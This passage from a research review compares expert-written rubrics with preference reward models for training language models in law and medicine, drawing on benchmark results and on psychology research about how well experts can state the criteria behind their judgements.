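A single list takes by far the least expert time. Experts could spend a full day discussing each of LexReward's criteria and would still finish in thirteen days, and the list would then serve any number of prompts. But a criterion that has to fit every case can't include the answer to a particular one. With "Cites the applicable statute", the judge has to work out which statute applies. A rubric for one case can name the article, so a judge with little legal knowledge can check for it. Gunjal and colleagues require that each item in a good rubric be assessable without outside knowledge of the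 field.

They also tested a fixed list, which did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. They attribute this to general criteria missing the requirements and common mistakes specific to each prompt. However, their list consisted of generic items, such as whether the response was concise and contained correct information, all weighted equally. The result is therefore weak evidence against a list that experts have developed for one field.

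Chen and colleagues report a theoretical objection that also applies to expert lists. For any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is a possible true measure of quality that is uncorrelated with the rubric's score. For example, if quality depended only on whether the urgent instruction came first, and that had no connection with the four things on the warfarin list, the list's score would be uncorrelated with quality. The theorem doesn't show that the qualities lawyers or doctors care about are of this kind, and a list written by people who hold those standards is more likely to track them than an arbitrary one. The risk of a mismatch grows with the variety of tasks the list has to cover.

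Templates are a middle option. Chen and colleagues' ExpertLongBench benchmark has a separate rubric for each type of long document in fields such as law and clinical care. LexReward similarly prescribes reasoning steps for each type of task. Writing one template per type is manageable for experts, but each template can only contain what cases of that type normally have in common.

An example from *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) shows how a template can fail in an unusual case. The benchmark has 223 workplace tasks that test whether a model notices what kind of problem it faces. In one, the model must write a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has driven colleagues away. A conventional plan would include collaborative goals and feedback from peers, and a template would presumably reward both. But according to the background documents, the engineer once sued an employer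 for wrongful termination. If he sues again, he can argue that colleagues refused to cooperate or that their feedback was a conspiracy. The rubric therefore fails any plan that contains those features. According to Maloo, every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

Rubrics for individual prompts can capture such details, but every new prompt needs its own rubric. If each of the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench took a physician five minutes, a made-up but modest figure, they would take about 4,000 hours in total. At the same rate, physicians would have needed about 16,000 hours for the 20,000 or so medical prompts for which Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics. For Maloo's rubrics, practitioners reviewed the expert reasoning and likely mistakes recorded for each task, at least three language models drafted criteria from those notes, and Maloo chose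 among the drafts.

If someone writing a rubric for one prompt works from a single reference answer, the criteria may describe that answer, and a different but equally good one will lose marks. And when every prompt has a separate rubric, there is no common list to reveal whether an important quality is missing from half of them.

### Criteria that test substance

At any of these levels, a criterion can be so easy to satisfy that it reveals little. In Maloo's example of a task about announcing layoffs, an early version of the rubric required the response to identify the surviving employees as the audience. A response could pass by repeating the task's wording. The revised criterion also requires the response to explain that these employees matter most because they determine the company's future and are the most likely to leave.

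Several of the benchmark's published design principles follow the same reasoning. A criterion should require an explanation of how something works, refer to specific data from the task, and test whether the response addresses a problem instead of merely mentioning it. Each criterion should test one thing, although a point and the reason for it count as one. A rubric should not ask for calculations that a practitioner wouldn't bother to do. A single criterion should cover all the facts that any model could copy from the documents, to check that the model has read the documents.

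These principles would change the warfarin rubric. The criterion "Refers the patient to the prescriber" tests acknowledgement, so a line saying "consult your doctor" satisfies it. A version that tests action might read "tells the patient not to take ibuprofen until they have spoken to the prescriber". Answer B opens with that instruction. If Answer A only lists the prescriber as someone to contact, it loses 3 points and scores 10/13, against 11/13 for B. The rubric then ranks B above A, as the clinicians did, with the same weights and no criterion for the order of the contents.

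Maloo also recommends testing a rubric on imagined answers before using it. Each KWBench rubric has five mandatory criteria, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. A competent answer should pass all five, a superficial one should fail one or two, and one that merely restates the task should fail at least three. If the imagined answers give different results, the rubric's writer revises the criteria. But the benchmark has no results from human experts, so nobody has yet confirmed that competent professionals would pass.

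Faults in a finished rubric can be hard to see. Aich and colleagues list nine, including missing criteria, vague language, duplicates, rigid insistence on one approach, and criteria that an answer can satisfy without doing the work. They introduced eight of these faults, one at a time, into 60 expert-written rubrics and asked a strong language model to name the fault or say there was none. The model was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier identified the fault in 75% of the damaged rubrics, but it relied on measured differences between each damaged rubric and its original, and someone writing a new rubric has no such original.

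## Which signal picks the better answer: direct comparisons

One way to compare a rubric with a preference reward model is to give both the same answers and see which answer each ranks highest. Cai and colleagues did this with their legal rubrics. For Element and Chain, five language models each answered every question, a scorer picked one of the five answers, and the researchers recorded how that answer did on an existing legal benchmark. For Style, the scorer had to rank an authentic court text above one written by a model.

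The table compares the raw rubric with two general preference models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B. LexRM is the researchers' own set of three reward models, one per dimension, trained on the rubric's scores.

| Scorer | Style | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.00 | 49.63 | 45.41 |
| Raw rubric | 79.00 | 60.27 | 47.80 |
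| Skywork-Qwen | 78.50 | 68.04 | 50.19 |
| Skywork-Llama | 52.50 | 57.64 | 49.83 |
| LexRM | 81.75 | 66.32 | 50.46 |

Skywork-Qwen, which used no legal taxonomy, beat the lawyers' rubric by nearly 8 points on Element and 2.4 on Chain. The rubric led on Style by half a point, or five pairs in 1,000, but sampling error alone is about 2.5 points either way in a test of that size.

Skywork-Llama did only slightly better than chance on Style and worse than the rubric on Element. Both Skywork models come from the same curation project, so the most likely cause of the difference between them is the underlying language model. Llama may handle Chinese legal prose less well, though Cai and colleagues didn't test this. A result for one preference model doesn't generalize to all preference models.

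### What counted as better

The Element benchmark has known answers, and its score averages five tasks: naming the statutes, naming the charges, giving the prison term, analysing a case and calculating a sum of money. For Chain, GPT-4o marks seven parts of a case analysis. Almost every answer identifies the plaintiff correctly, so that part scores about 96 whichever answer the scorer picks, which keeps the overall scores close together. LexRM's lead of 0.27 points over Skywork-Qwen on Chain is too small to be strong evidence that it picks better answers.

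The Style test ought to suit the Style rubric, which measures resemblance to court judgments. Skywork-Qwen did about as well without any such measure.

These tests measure how well each signal picks out answers that are correct or sound like a court's. None of them included data on which answer lawyers would rather use, and an expert might prefer a different one.

### How LexRM learns from the rubric

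For LexRM, Cai and colleagues paired rubric-scored answers in three ways: the best of five with the second best, a strong answer with a middling one, and a middling answer with a much weaker one. For each dimension, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model built on Qwen3-8B to these pairs.

LexRM beat the rubric on all three dimensions without any further expert input at this stage. On Element, it closed 6 points of the 7.8-point gap between the rubric and Skywork-Qwen. Cai and colleagues attribute these gains to the finer distinctions they had hoped for, which let LexRM separate answers that the rubric scores equally.

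Noise is another possible explanation. Suppose the rubric ranks the better of two answers first only 60% of the time, and its mistakes are random. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to many such pairs learns a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the better kind of answer. The gap is small but positive, so the model ranks the better kind first every time. The model can therefore outperform the rubric it learned from, even if the rubric never gives a tie.

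The student may also have had relevant knowledge before this training. LexRM-Element was trained on 2,244 pairs for two epochs in batches of 32, or about 140 updates, at a very low learning rate, so much of its knowledge of prison terms presumably comes from Qwen3-8B. Training the same model on the same pairs with scrambled labels would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

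### Ties or missing criteria

Finer scoring would fix the rubric's deficit if ties caused most of it, but experts would have to change the criteria if the rubric measures the wrong things. The results for the five Element tasks give some idea of which problem matters more.

| Element task | Random choice | Raw rubric | LexRM | Skywork-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 53.37 | 79.04 | 77.72 | 75.97 |
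| Charges | 46.34 | 57.03 | 57.80 | 57.84 |
| Prison term | 28.46 | 33.10 | 44.70 | 49.80 |
| Case analysis | 35.88 | 39.40 | 59.20 | 64.20 |
| Financial calculation | 84.12 | 92.80 | 92.20 | 92.40 |

The rubric did better than the other signals on statutes and about as well on charges and calculations. It trailed overall only because of prison terms and case analysis, where it did little better than chance.

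Ties probably explain only a small part of the gap between the rubric and Skywork-Qwen. Suppose the rubric did as well as Skywork-Qwen whenever it separated the answers and chose at random whenever all five tied. If t is the share of tied questions, the rubric's score on case analysis would be 35.88t + 64.20(1 − t). To get the actual 39.40, t has to be 0.88, and the same calculation for prison terms gives 0.78. But when Cai and colleagues built their Element pairs, only about 18% of questions failed to produce a pair. At that rate, ties would explain about 5 of the 25 points between the two scorers on case analysis. This estimate is rough because a tie between just the top two answers also does some harm, and because the 18% comes from a different set of questions than the test.

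The way the program resolved ties could change how to interpret these results. When Cai and colleagues scored answers on a single criterion, the picks for prison terms scored 17.5 using only the decision and 7.6 using only the parties, both far worse than random picks. Random tie-breaking can't explain scores that low. Perhaps the answers with the most detail about the parties tended to give the wrong term. Or perhaps the program always took the first model's answer in a tie, and that model was bad at prison terms. Three different criteria scored exactly 93.00 on financial calculation, which is some evidence for the second explanation. If it is right, ties on about 40% of questions would account for the deficit on prison terms, but it would take ties on nearly 80% to account for the deficit on case analysis.

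Cai and colleagues don't report the rubric's tie rate or its accuracy on untied questions, so the split between the two explanations remains uncertain. For prison terms, though, both may describe the same fault. The rubric covers the decision, and its instructions give a high score to answers that name a specific penalty. Five answers with five different prison terms are all specific, and a judge that can't identify the correct term has little basis for scoring one above another.

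The last 1.7 points of Skywork-Qwen's lead on Element might reflect qualities that general preferences cover and the legal taxonomy doesn't. They might equally be due to Skywork-Qwen training on more than 10,000 times as many pairs.

A medical study gives some independent evidence that ties make training less effective. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trains policies on model-written criteria and uses pairwise comparisons to recover a training signal when rubric rewards tie exactly. In its ablations, adding these comparisons improved generalisation more than switching to three-state scoring of criteria did, but the scoring change improved medical performance more.

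A rubric can also score well when every tie counts as an error. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tests a system under this rule. A model rather than an expert writes the rubric, and a judge with access to tools applies it to each answer separately. The system averaged 69.1% on benchmarks of preference pairs, compared with 65.8% and 65.6% for two much larger reward models that reason in writing before they give a verdict. Without special training, the system's 4-billion-parameter base model averaged only 57.0% as both rubric writer and judge. The same rubric procedure can therefore score below or above a competing reward model, depending on which models write and apply the criteria.

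### Single criteria and a merged model

The single-criterion experiment also shows how much each part of the taxonomy adds. On Element, statutes alone scored 59.95, compared with 60.27 for all four criteria together. On Chain, completeness alone scored 47.43, compared with 47.80 for the full set. For Style, the researchers split the five features into two groups. Vocabulary alone scored 76.5, sentence structure and word combinations scored 77.5, and all five features together scored 79.0.

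The full rubric scored highest each time, though on Element and Chain one criterion accounted for nearly all of its performance. Cai and colleagues argue that using several criteria keeps an irrelevant one from deciding the outcome. Their figures support this, since choosing answers only by their treatment of the parties scored 49.57 on Element, no better than choosing at random.

Cai and colleagues also tried to combine the three LexRM models into one without further training. They subtracted the shared starting model's parameters from each trained model's parameters to isolate the change from training, then added all three changes to the starting model. The changes were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03, so there was some hope that they wouldn't interfere with each other.

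The merged model scored 65.77 on Element, close to the specialist's 66.32. On Style, it fell from 81.75 to 69.75. On Chain, it scored 46.84, below the raw rubric and not far above random choice. Low similarity is weak evidence of independence, because two random directions in a space of billions of parameters are almost always nearly perpendicular.

### Training policies with LexRM

Because picking a good answer from five is easier than teaching a model to write one, Cai and colleagues trained a separate Qwen3-8B policy for each dimension. They first fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers to 1,000 questions, then ran GRPO on another 1,000. One version of GRPO used LexRM as the reward. The other used a rule that compared the answer with the known outcome or, for Style, measured its word overlap with a reference text. They also ran DPO on the preference pairs, starting from the original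 Qwen3-8B.

| Policy | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| DPO on rubric-scored pairs | 5.21 | 58.13 | 54.47 |
| Fine-tuned on top answers | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Then GRPO with a rule | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Then GRPO with LexRM | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The strongest result is on the Element benchmark, where LexRM added 6 points to the fine-tuned policy's score and the outcome rule added 0.24, even though the rule used the correct answers and LexRM didn't. The rule improved statute prediction by 5 points but reduced accuracy on financial calculations from 81.8 to 75.8, while LexRM raised it to 89.8. Cai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the final answer gives too little guidance on the reasoning behind it. Element checks answers against known solutions, so a policy couldn't do well merely by satisfying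 a rubric.

The other results are less convincing. On Chain, LexRM improved on fine-tuning by only 0.4 points, and the policy still scored lower than the untrained model on its legal basis. Half of the Style score comes from comparing the text's features with those of authentic court writing, much as the Style reward does.

Cai and colleagues did not train a policy against Skywork-Qwen or any other general preference model, and they did not run GRPO against the raw rubric. Skywork-Qwen picked better Element answers than LexRM, so it might have trained a better policy too. But the policy might also have learned to exploit some bias in Skywork-Qwen that doesn't matter when the scorer only chooses among five existing answers.

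### Rubrics as Rewards and its baselines

Gunjal and colleagues also report large gains from rubrics, but over a different kind of baseline. In their main medical experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using an average of 7.5 machine-written criteria per prompt. In the smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts, physicians' rubrics and synthetic rubrics written from reference answers beat a judge's direct ratings by 11 to 12 points, and ratings made by comparison with a reference answer by 3 to 4.

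Neither baseline is a preference reward model, so the comparison shows only that a judge does better with criteria than without them. Gunjal and colleagues criticise preference models for overfitting to length and formatting, but they cite earlier work for this claim and don't train against one.

How much the criteria helped also depended on the judge. In further runs with four judges, the policies trained with rubrics scored between 0.1 and 4.7 points higher than those trained on direct ratings, with the largest gain coming from the smallest Qwen judge. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubrics, written without a reference answer, as significantly better than rating against a reference, but the scores were 32.0% for the rubrics and 31.7% for the ratings, reported with no margin of error.

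HealthBench may favour policies trained on criteria, so GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a fairer check. Rubric training improved on direct ratings by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. The two tests cover different fields, so the scoring method may not be the only reason for the difference.

In another experiment, judges had to tell 3,027 clinician-approved answers from deliberately worsened versions. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate. But the model that worsened the answers had instructions such as removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. A checklist helps judges catch faults like these more than it helps them see that an answer opens with the wrong thing.

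Including more criteria in the rubrics seems to have helped more than weighting them by importance. Using only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%.

### Generic lists and adapted taxonomies

It isn't surprising that the fixed list Gunjal and colleagues tried did poorly. Its four criteria were only that an answer be correct, complete, concise and useful, and an instruction to check for correctness and completeness doesn't help a judge that can already recognize them in a medical answer.

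An expert taxonomy can do much better if a model adapts it to the question. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with physicians to organise 119 principles by the urgency of the case, the degree of uncertainty, whether the user is a professional, and the task. For each new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the situation, and the matching principles (about 23 on average) become a short list of checkable criteria.

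Lyu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 7,034 questions with different rubrics. The model scored 51.1% on HealthBench with rubrics based on the principles, 51.0% with rubrics that physicians had edited question by question, and 46.9% with unedited machine drafts. On five measures from two other benchmarks, the physician-edited rubrics did better than those based on the principles by 1 to 4 points. The principles therefore work nearly as well as individual editing, but they depend on it because the researchers distilled them from the edited rubrics.

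### The missing comparison

We found no study that compares training the same policy on criteria with training it on choices from the same experts. That comparison is needed to separate the effect of the signal's form from the effect of its source. Two studies from 2026 come close.

In *ProMedical*, a study from the company Xunfei Healthcare, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO with several rewards. One came from a reward model given medical criteria that a language model had drafted under physicians' supervision. Another came from UltraMedical-Preference, an existing set of medical preference pairs. The policy trained with the criteria-based reward did better on HealthBench and on the company's own benchmark. However, both benchmarks score answers by rubric, and the two rewards came from different data.

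Geng and colleagues compared the reward models more directly. Their full model, which was given the criteria, ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly on their benchmark, compared with 83.2% for a version that gave one holistic score. Physicians had produced the benchmark's correct rankings by applying the rubrics, so the holistic version had to match rankings based on rubrics it wasn't given.

Another experiment kept the answer pairs fixed and changed the labels. A model trained on the original UltraMedical preferences scored 80.5 on that dataset's benchmark. With labels from ProMedical's rubrics it scored 81.9, and with labels from rubrics made by the method of Gunjal and colleagues it scored 79.0. When the model also received the criteria one at a time, the two rubric scores rose to 83.6 and 81.3. Without the criteria, the choice of rubric mattered more than the choice between rubrics and preferences.

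Lyu and colleagues have the data for the full comparison. For each of 7,034 questions, three physicians chose between two answers, and physicians then revised a rubric. The majority votes would be enough to fit a Bradley–Terry model and train the same policy on its scores, but Lyu and colleagues report training only on rubrics. The comparison would still somewhat favour the rubrics, because GPT-5.1 drafted each one after being given the physicians' preferred answer.

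## What experts say they judge by, and what their scores show

A domain taxonomy depends on experts being able to say what they look for. An expert who judges well may still omit or misdescribe some of it, and a policy trained on the resulting criteria will learn from that description rather than from the expert's judgment.

### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for what people know but can't put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with the example of a cyclist, who can keep their balance without being able to say how, and may even have the wrong idea about it. The cyclist relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole.

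Polanyi argues that experts recognise things they can't fully describe. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but their description of it would usually fit millions of others. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students can't use the list until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher.

A taxonomy can therefore fall short in two ways. The clinicians in the warfarin example might be influenced by how soon an answer gives the urgent instruction without realizing it, so nobody writes a criterion for it. Even a written criterion takes skill to apply, as when a judge has to decide whether "ask your doctor" counts as a referral. Similarly, Polanyi says that if a lesson works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow it, the teacher hasn't fully defined what to do.

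Tacit knowledge can sometimes be made explicit, though. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and Polanyi describes how the British police built a suspect's likeness by letting witnesses choose from 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features. The likeness was only one clue among others. By this account, an expert's first list of criteria will probably be incomplete, but careful observation can extend it.

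### The reasons people give

People can also name reasons that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

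Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by looking back at how they made it. For example, the weave of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. Their article reports an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tests this idea. Participants read a file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them.

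The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Quality rated | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but outsiders also guessed these influences accurately. For the other three qualities, participants' reports bore little relation to what had influenced them, yet still resembled the outsiders' guesses. If experts are like this, a questionnaire about their criteria partly records what people in their field think should matter.

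This may not apply to lawyers and doctors. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Other psychologists have criticised the statistics in the job-application experiment and argue that people do have some access to their reasons.

The theory also predicts that professionals will explain their own judgments more accurately. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review of studies that asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how heavily they relied on each piece of information, then compared the answers with weights calculated from their decisions. The studies found serious discrepancies, but nearly all found some agreement too. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to training, because these professions teach explicit rules for weighing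 evidence. By this reasoning, lawyers should explain fairly reliably how they judge the citing of statutes, which law schools teach, but less reliably why a particular letter seems trustworthy.

### Nine experts and a questionnaire

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota et al., 2026) tests whether experts' stated criteria help a language model reproduce their scores. Three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry scored business proposals, generated from patents, on six dimensions: technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity, market size and competitive advantage. The experts later filled in a questionnaire about their professional background and how they assigned scores on each dimension. It also asked them to score some example proposals and explain their scores.

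The researchers then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, give the same scores as each expert. In the main comparison they used AlphaEdit, which was designed to correct facts by changing a model's parameters directly. They edited the model with a few proposals the expert had scored, along with the expert's background alone, the background and criteria, or the whole questionnaire. Accuracy is the percentage of test cases in which the model gave exactly the expert's score.

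| Expert | Background | With criteria | With criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.78 | 35.81 | 35.41 |
| B | 31.88 | 28.99 | 26.09 |
| C | 23.26 | 20.93 | 23.26 |
| D | 20.31 | 20.31 | 15.62 |
| E | 22.81 | 19.30 | 19.30 |
| F | 28.23 | 27.42 | 25.00 |
| G | 31.67 | 18.33 | 21.67 |
| H | 34.44 | 31.11 | 26.67 |
| I | 38.57 | 34.29 | 25.71 |

Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13.34 points for Expert G, and raised it only for Expert A. The average fell from 29.4% to 26.3%, and adding the experts' reasoning as well lowered it to 24.3%. Examples were more useful than criteria. Editing the model with a single scored proposal raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, and ordinary fine-tuning on each expert's scores, without the questionnaire, reached an average of 33.3%.

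Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts rely on tacit knowledge missing from their written rules. That may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of it.

The paper doesn't report the number of test cases per expert, but the percentages fit small sets of 43 to 148. If the sets are that small, six of the seven declines amount to one to three cases each, and the seventh, Expert G's, to eight cases out of 60. Even if criteria made no difference and accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time.

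The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria may be rationalisations. Criteria that an expert writes first and then applies might match the scores better.

The editing method matters too. A judge reads the rubric while scoring an answer, whereas AlphaEdit is meant to build the expert's way of scoring into the model's parameters, and a long passage of criteria may work poorly as an edit. Lin and colleagues didn't try putting the criteria in the prompt instead, and they used only one small model.

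Finally, counting exact matches can hide an improvement. Suppose the criteria helped the model rank the proposals correctly but made it score each one a point too low. Its accuracy would be zero, but the error would not harm training with methods such as GRPO, which only compare answers to the same prompt.

The results by dimension suggest that the level of the scores was a real problem. Accuracy, averaged over experts and numbers of edits, was 33% to 36% on technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 10% on competitive advantage, 6% on need validity and 4% on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that the first three can be judged from the text, while the others need outside knowledge or value judgements. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, and elsewhere the paper lists it among the dimensions that often need outside knowledge. An accuracy of 4% is worse than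 random guessing on any scale with ten or fewer levels. A model that merely lacked an expert's sense of what is innovative should do about as well as chance, so one that does this much worse is probably using a different part of the scale from the experts.

The experts weren't perfectly consistent either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, while 37.5% of scores rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Those percentages would fit as few as eight cases, so the rate is very uncertain. But if experts match their own earlier scores that rarely, a model that matches them in 28% of cases is closer to the practical limit than it looks. The edited model still made larger errors, missing by two points or more in 42% of cases, while every rescored proposal stayed within one point of its original score.

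### Formulas fitted to an expert's decisions

Older research on clinical judgement is more favourable to explicit rules. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, proposed describing a clinician's judgement as a weighted sum of the information on each patient. The researcher gives the clinician cases described entirely in numbers or categories, records the judgements, and uses regression to find the weights that best predict them. Hoffman called this representation "paramorphic" because the formula imitates the clinician's judgements but may not describe how the clinician reaches them.

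Such a formula can be more accurate than the person it imitates. Suppose a clinician rates answers to the warfarin question out of 10. Without realising it, she starts from 3, adds 3 if the urgent instruction comes first, and adds 2 if the answer names the bleeding risk. Her mood then randomly raises or lowers each rating by 2.

| Answer | Usual rating | On a harsh day | On a generous day |
|---|---|---|---|
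| Urgent instruction first, risk named | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Urgent instruction first only | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Risk named only | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 5 |

If she reads the best answer on a harsh day and the second-best on a generous one, she rates them 6 and 8 and gets the order wrong. If her moods are random, this happens a quarter of the time. A researcher who averages many of her ratings of each answer will get 8, 6, 5 and 3, and can find the weights of 3 and 2 by subtraction. The resulting formula applies her standards without the effect of mood, so it ranks the answers correctly every time.

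The researcher never asked her for the weights. If asked, she might say that naming the risk is worth 4 points and putting the urgent instruction first is worth only 1. A formula with those weights would give 7 to the answer that only names the risk and 4 to the one that only puts the urgent instruction first, but she usually ranks them the other way round. The success of fitted formulas is therefore evidence that explicit rules can represent much of an expert's judgement, but it doesn't show that experts can state those rules.

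Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula with 11 weights, one per test scale, to each psychologist's ratings. A typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. The formula did better than the psychologist it was fitted to for 26 of the 29 psychologists.

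The reason can be written as an equation:

psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + extra

formula's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the test scales, G is how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that best sum, and Rₛ is how well the formula reproduces the psychologist's own ratings. The "extra" term is valid judgement that a weighted sum can't represent, such as recognising a combination of scores that is more informative than the scores added together. Goldberg's averages were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for Rₑ and 0.77 for Rₛ, so the formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by Rₛ reduces this to 0.24, and the extra judgement adds only about 0.05.

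That 0.05 is small, but it matters because the psychologists knew something their formulas left out. Goldberg also averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, which cancels out much of the individual psychologists' inconsistency. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, against 0.33 for a formula fitted to those averages. With less inconsistency to remove, the formula lost its advantage, and the knowledge it left out put the experts slightly ahead.

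The formulas may not need the expert's weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a formula for graduate admissions at the University of Oregon that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college. The total correlated 0.48 with faculty's later ratings of the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings, although only 23 students had comparable committee ratings. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that formulas with random weights also beat human judges.

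Dawes concludes that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

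This may be the best argument for a taxonomy, in which experts choose the qualities that matter and a fixed rule adds up the scores. But the psychologists in these studies worked from information that was already numerical, while applying a legal rubric requires judging whether the reasoning is sound. The benefit was also modest in Goldberg's data, and *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) likewise predicts that fitted formulas will improve judgements only slightly. There is also at least one disputed exception. Dawes reports that 43 bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than their formulas did, but after Goldberg rescaled the financial data, most of the formulas did better than the officers.

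A formula can also reproduce experts' judgements and still be wrong. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a formula matched their ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. For many legal and medical answers, no one ever measures an outcome comparable to the yield, so the experts' opinion becomes the standard. A formula can then reduce the inconsistencies in their judgements, but it can't correct a mistake they all make.

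### Criteria that change during grading

Experts' standards can also change as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who were grading a language model's outputs and setting up automatic checks for them. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to revise those criteria, a pattern the paper calls criteria drift. Some of the criteria depended on which outputs they had seen. For example, a clinician may never think to write "does not tell the patient to stop taking warfarin" until they see an answer that tells the patient to stop.

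A list written before the experts read any answers will therefore lack some criteria that they would consider obvious afterward. LexReward's experts avoided part of this problem by studying language models' errors before settling their taxonomy. Drift also makes the grades uneven, because an expert who discovers a criterion at the fiftieth answer hasn't applied it to the first 49. Regrading those answers with the final list would fix this.

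Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading*, argues that a university marker can find a piece of work better or worse as a whole than its marks on the preset criteria suggest, and may notice a quality that matters for that piece but isn't among the criteria. Adding more criteria wouldn't solve the problem, because the next piece could be good in some other way. Sadler argues from the nature of such judgements and doesn't measure how often this happens.

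Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, similarly say that experienced teachers form a view of an essay's coherence and reasoning before applying formal criteria. They give this as a reason for their system's design, not as a finding. If it is true, the early impression may influence the marks on each criterion. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both, yet most students found them attractive if they saw the warm version and irritating if they saw the cold one. Students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings, and those who saw the cold version believed that his accent and manner had made them dislike him. An expert filling in a rubric may likewise be recording one overall impression several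 times.

### Omissions and inconsistencies

Asking experts for criteria works best for standards their profession teaches and for faults they notice when they read real answers. It is less likely to reveal qualities that affect their judgments without their noticing, or how several qualities combine.

Repeated questioning may reveal more about how experts judge than a questionnaire does. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that experts writing alone skip steps that seem obvious to them. In their method, a second person questions a literary expert about each judgement, and stops when more questions would only produce invented reasons. They fine-tuned a small model on about 100 of the resulting explanations, and it became more sensitive to literary constraints on a test of 20 items. This is weak evidence that questioning recovers what a questionnaire misses, because the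 test is very small and uses the researchers' own measure of sensitivity.

When an expert's choice conflicts with the taxonomy, the taxonomy may have omitted something or the expert may have been inconsistent. Having the expert judge the same answers again can help show which. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the rubric on 30 of 100 pairs of answers, and judges those 30 again months later, after forgetting her choices. If her choices on those pairs were random, she would disagree with the rubric again on about 15. If she disagrees again on 27, the rubric is probably missing something she consistently responds to. Experts could then look through those 27 pairs for a new criterion. If many experts share the preference and still can't write it down, a model trained on their choices may be able to predict it even though the written criteria can't.

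If she repeats only about 15 of her choices, a new criterion won't help, though averaging several judgements of each pair might. She may also have changed her mind for a good reason, which asking her about the changed choices could reveal. Lin and colleagues' rescoring can't distinguish these possibilities, because it records only that the scores changed.

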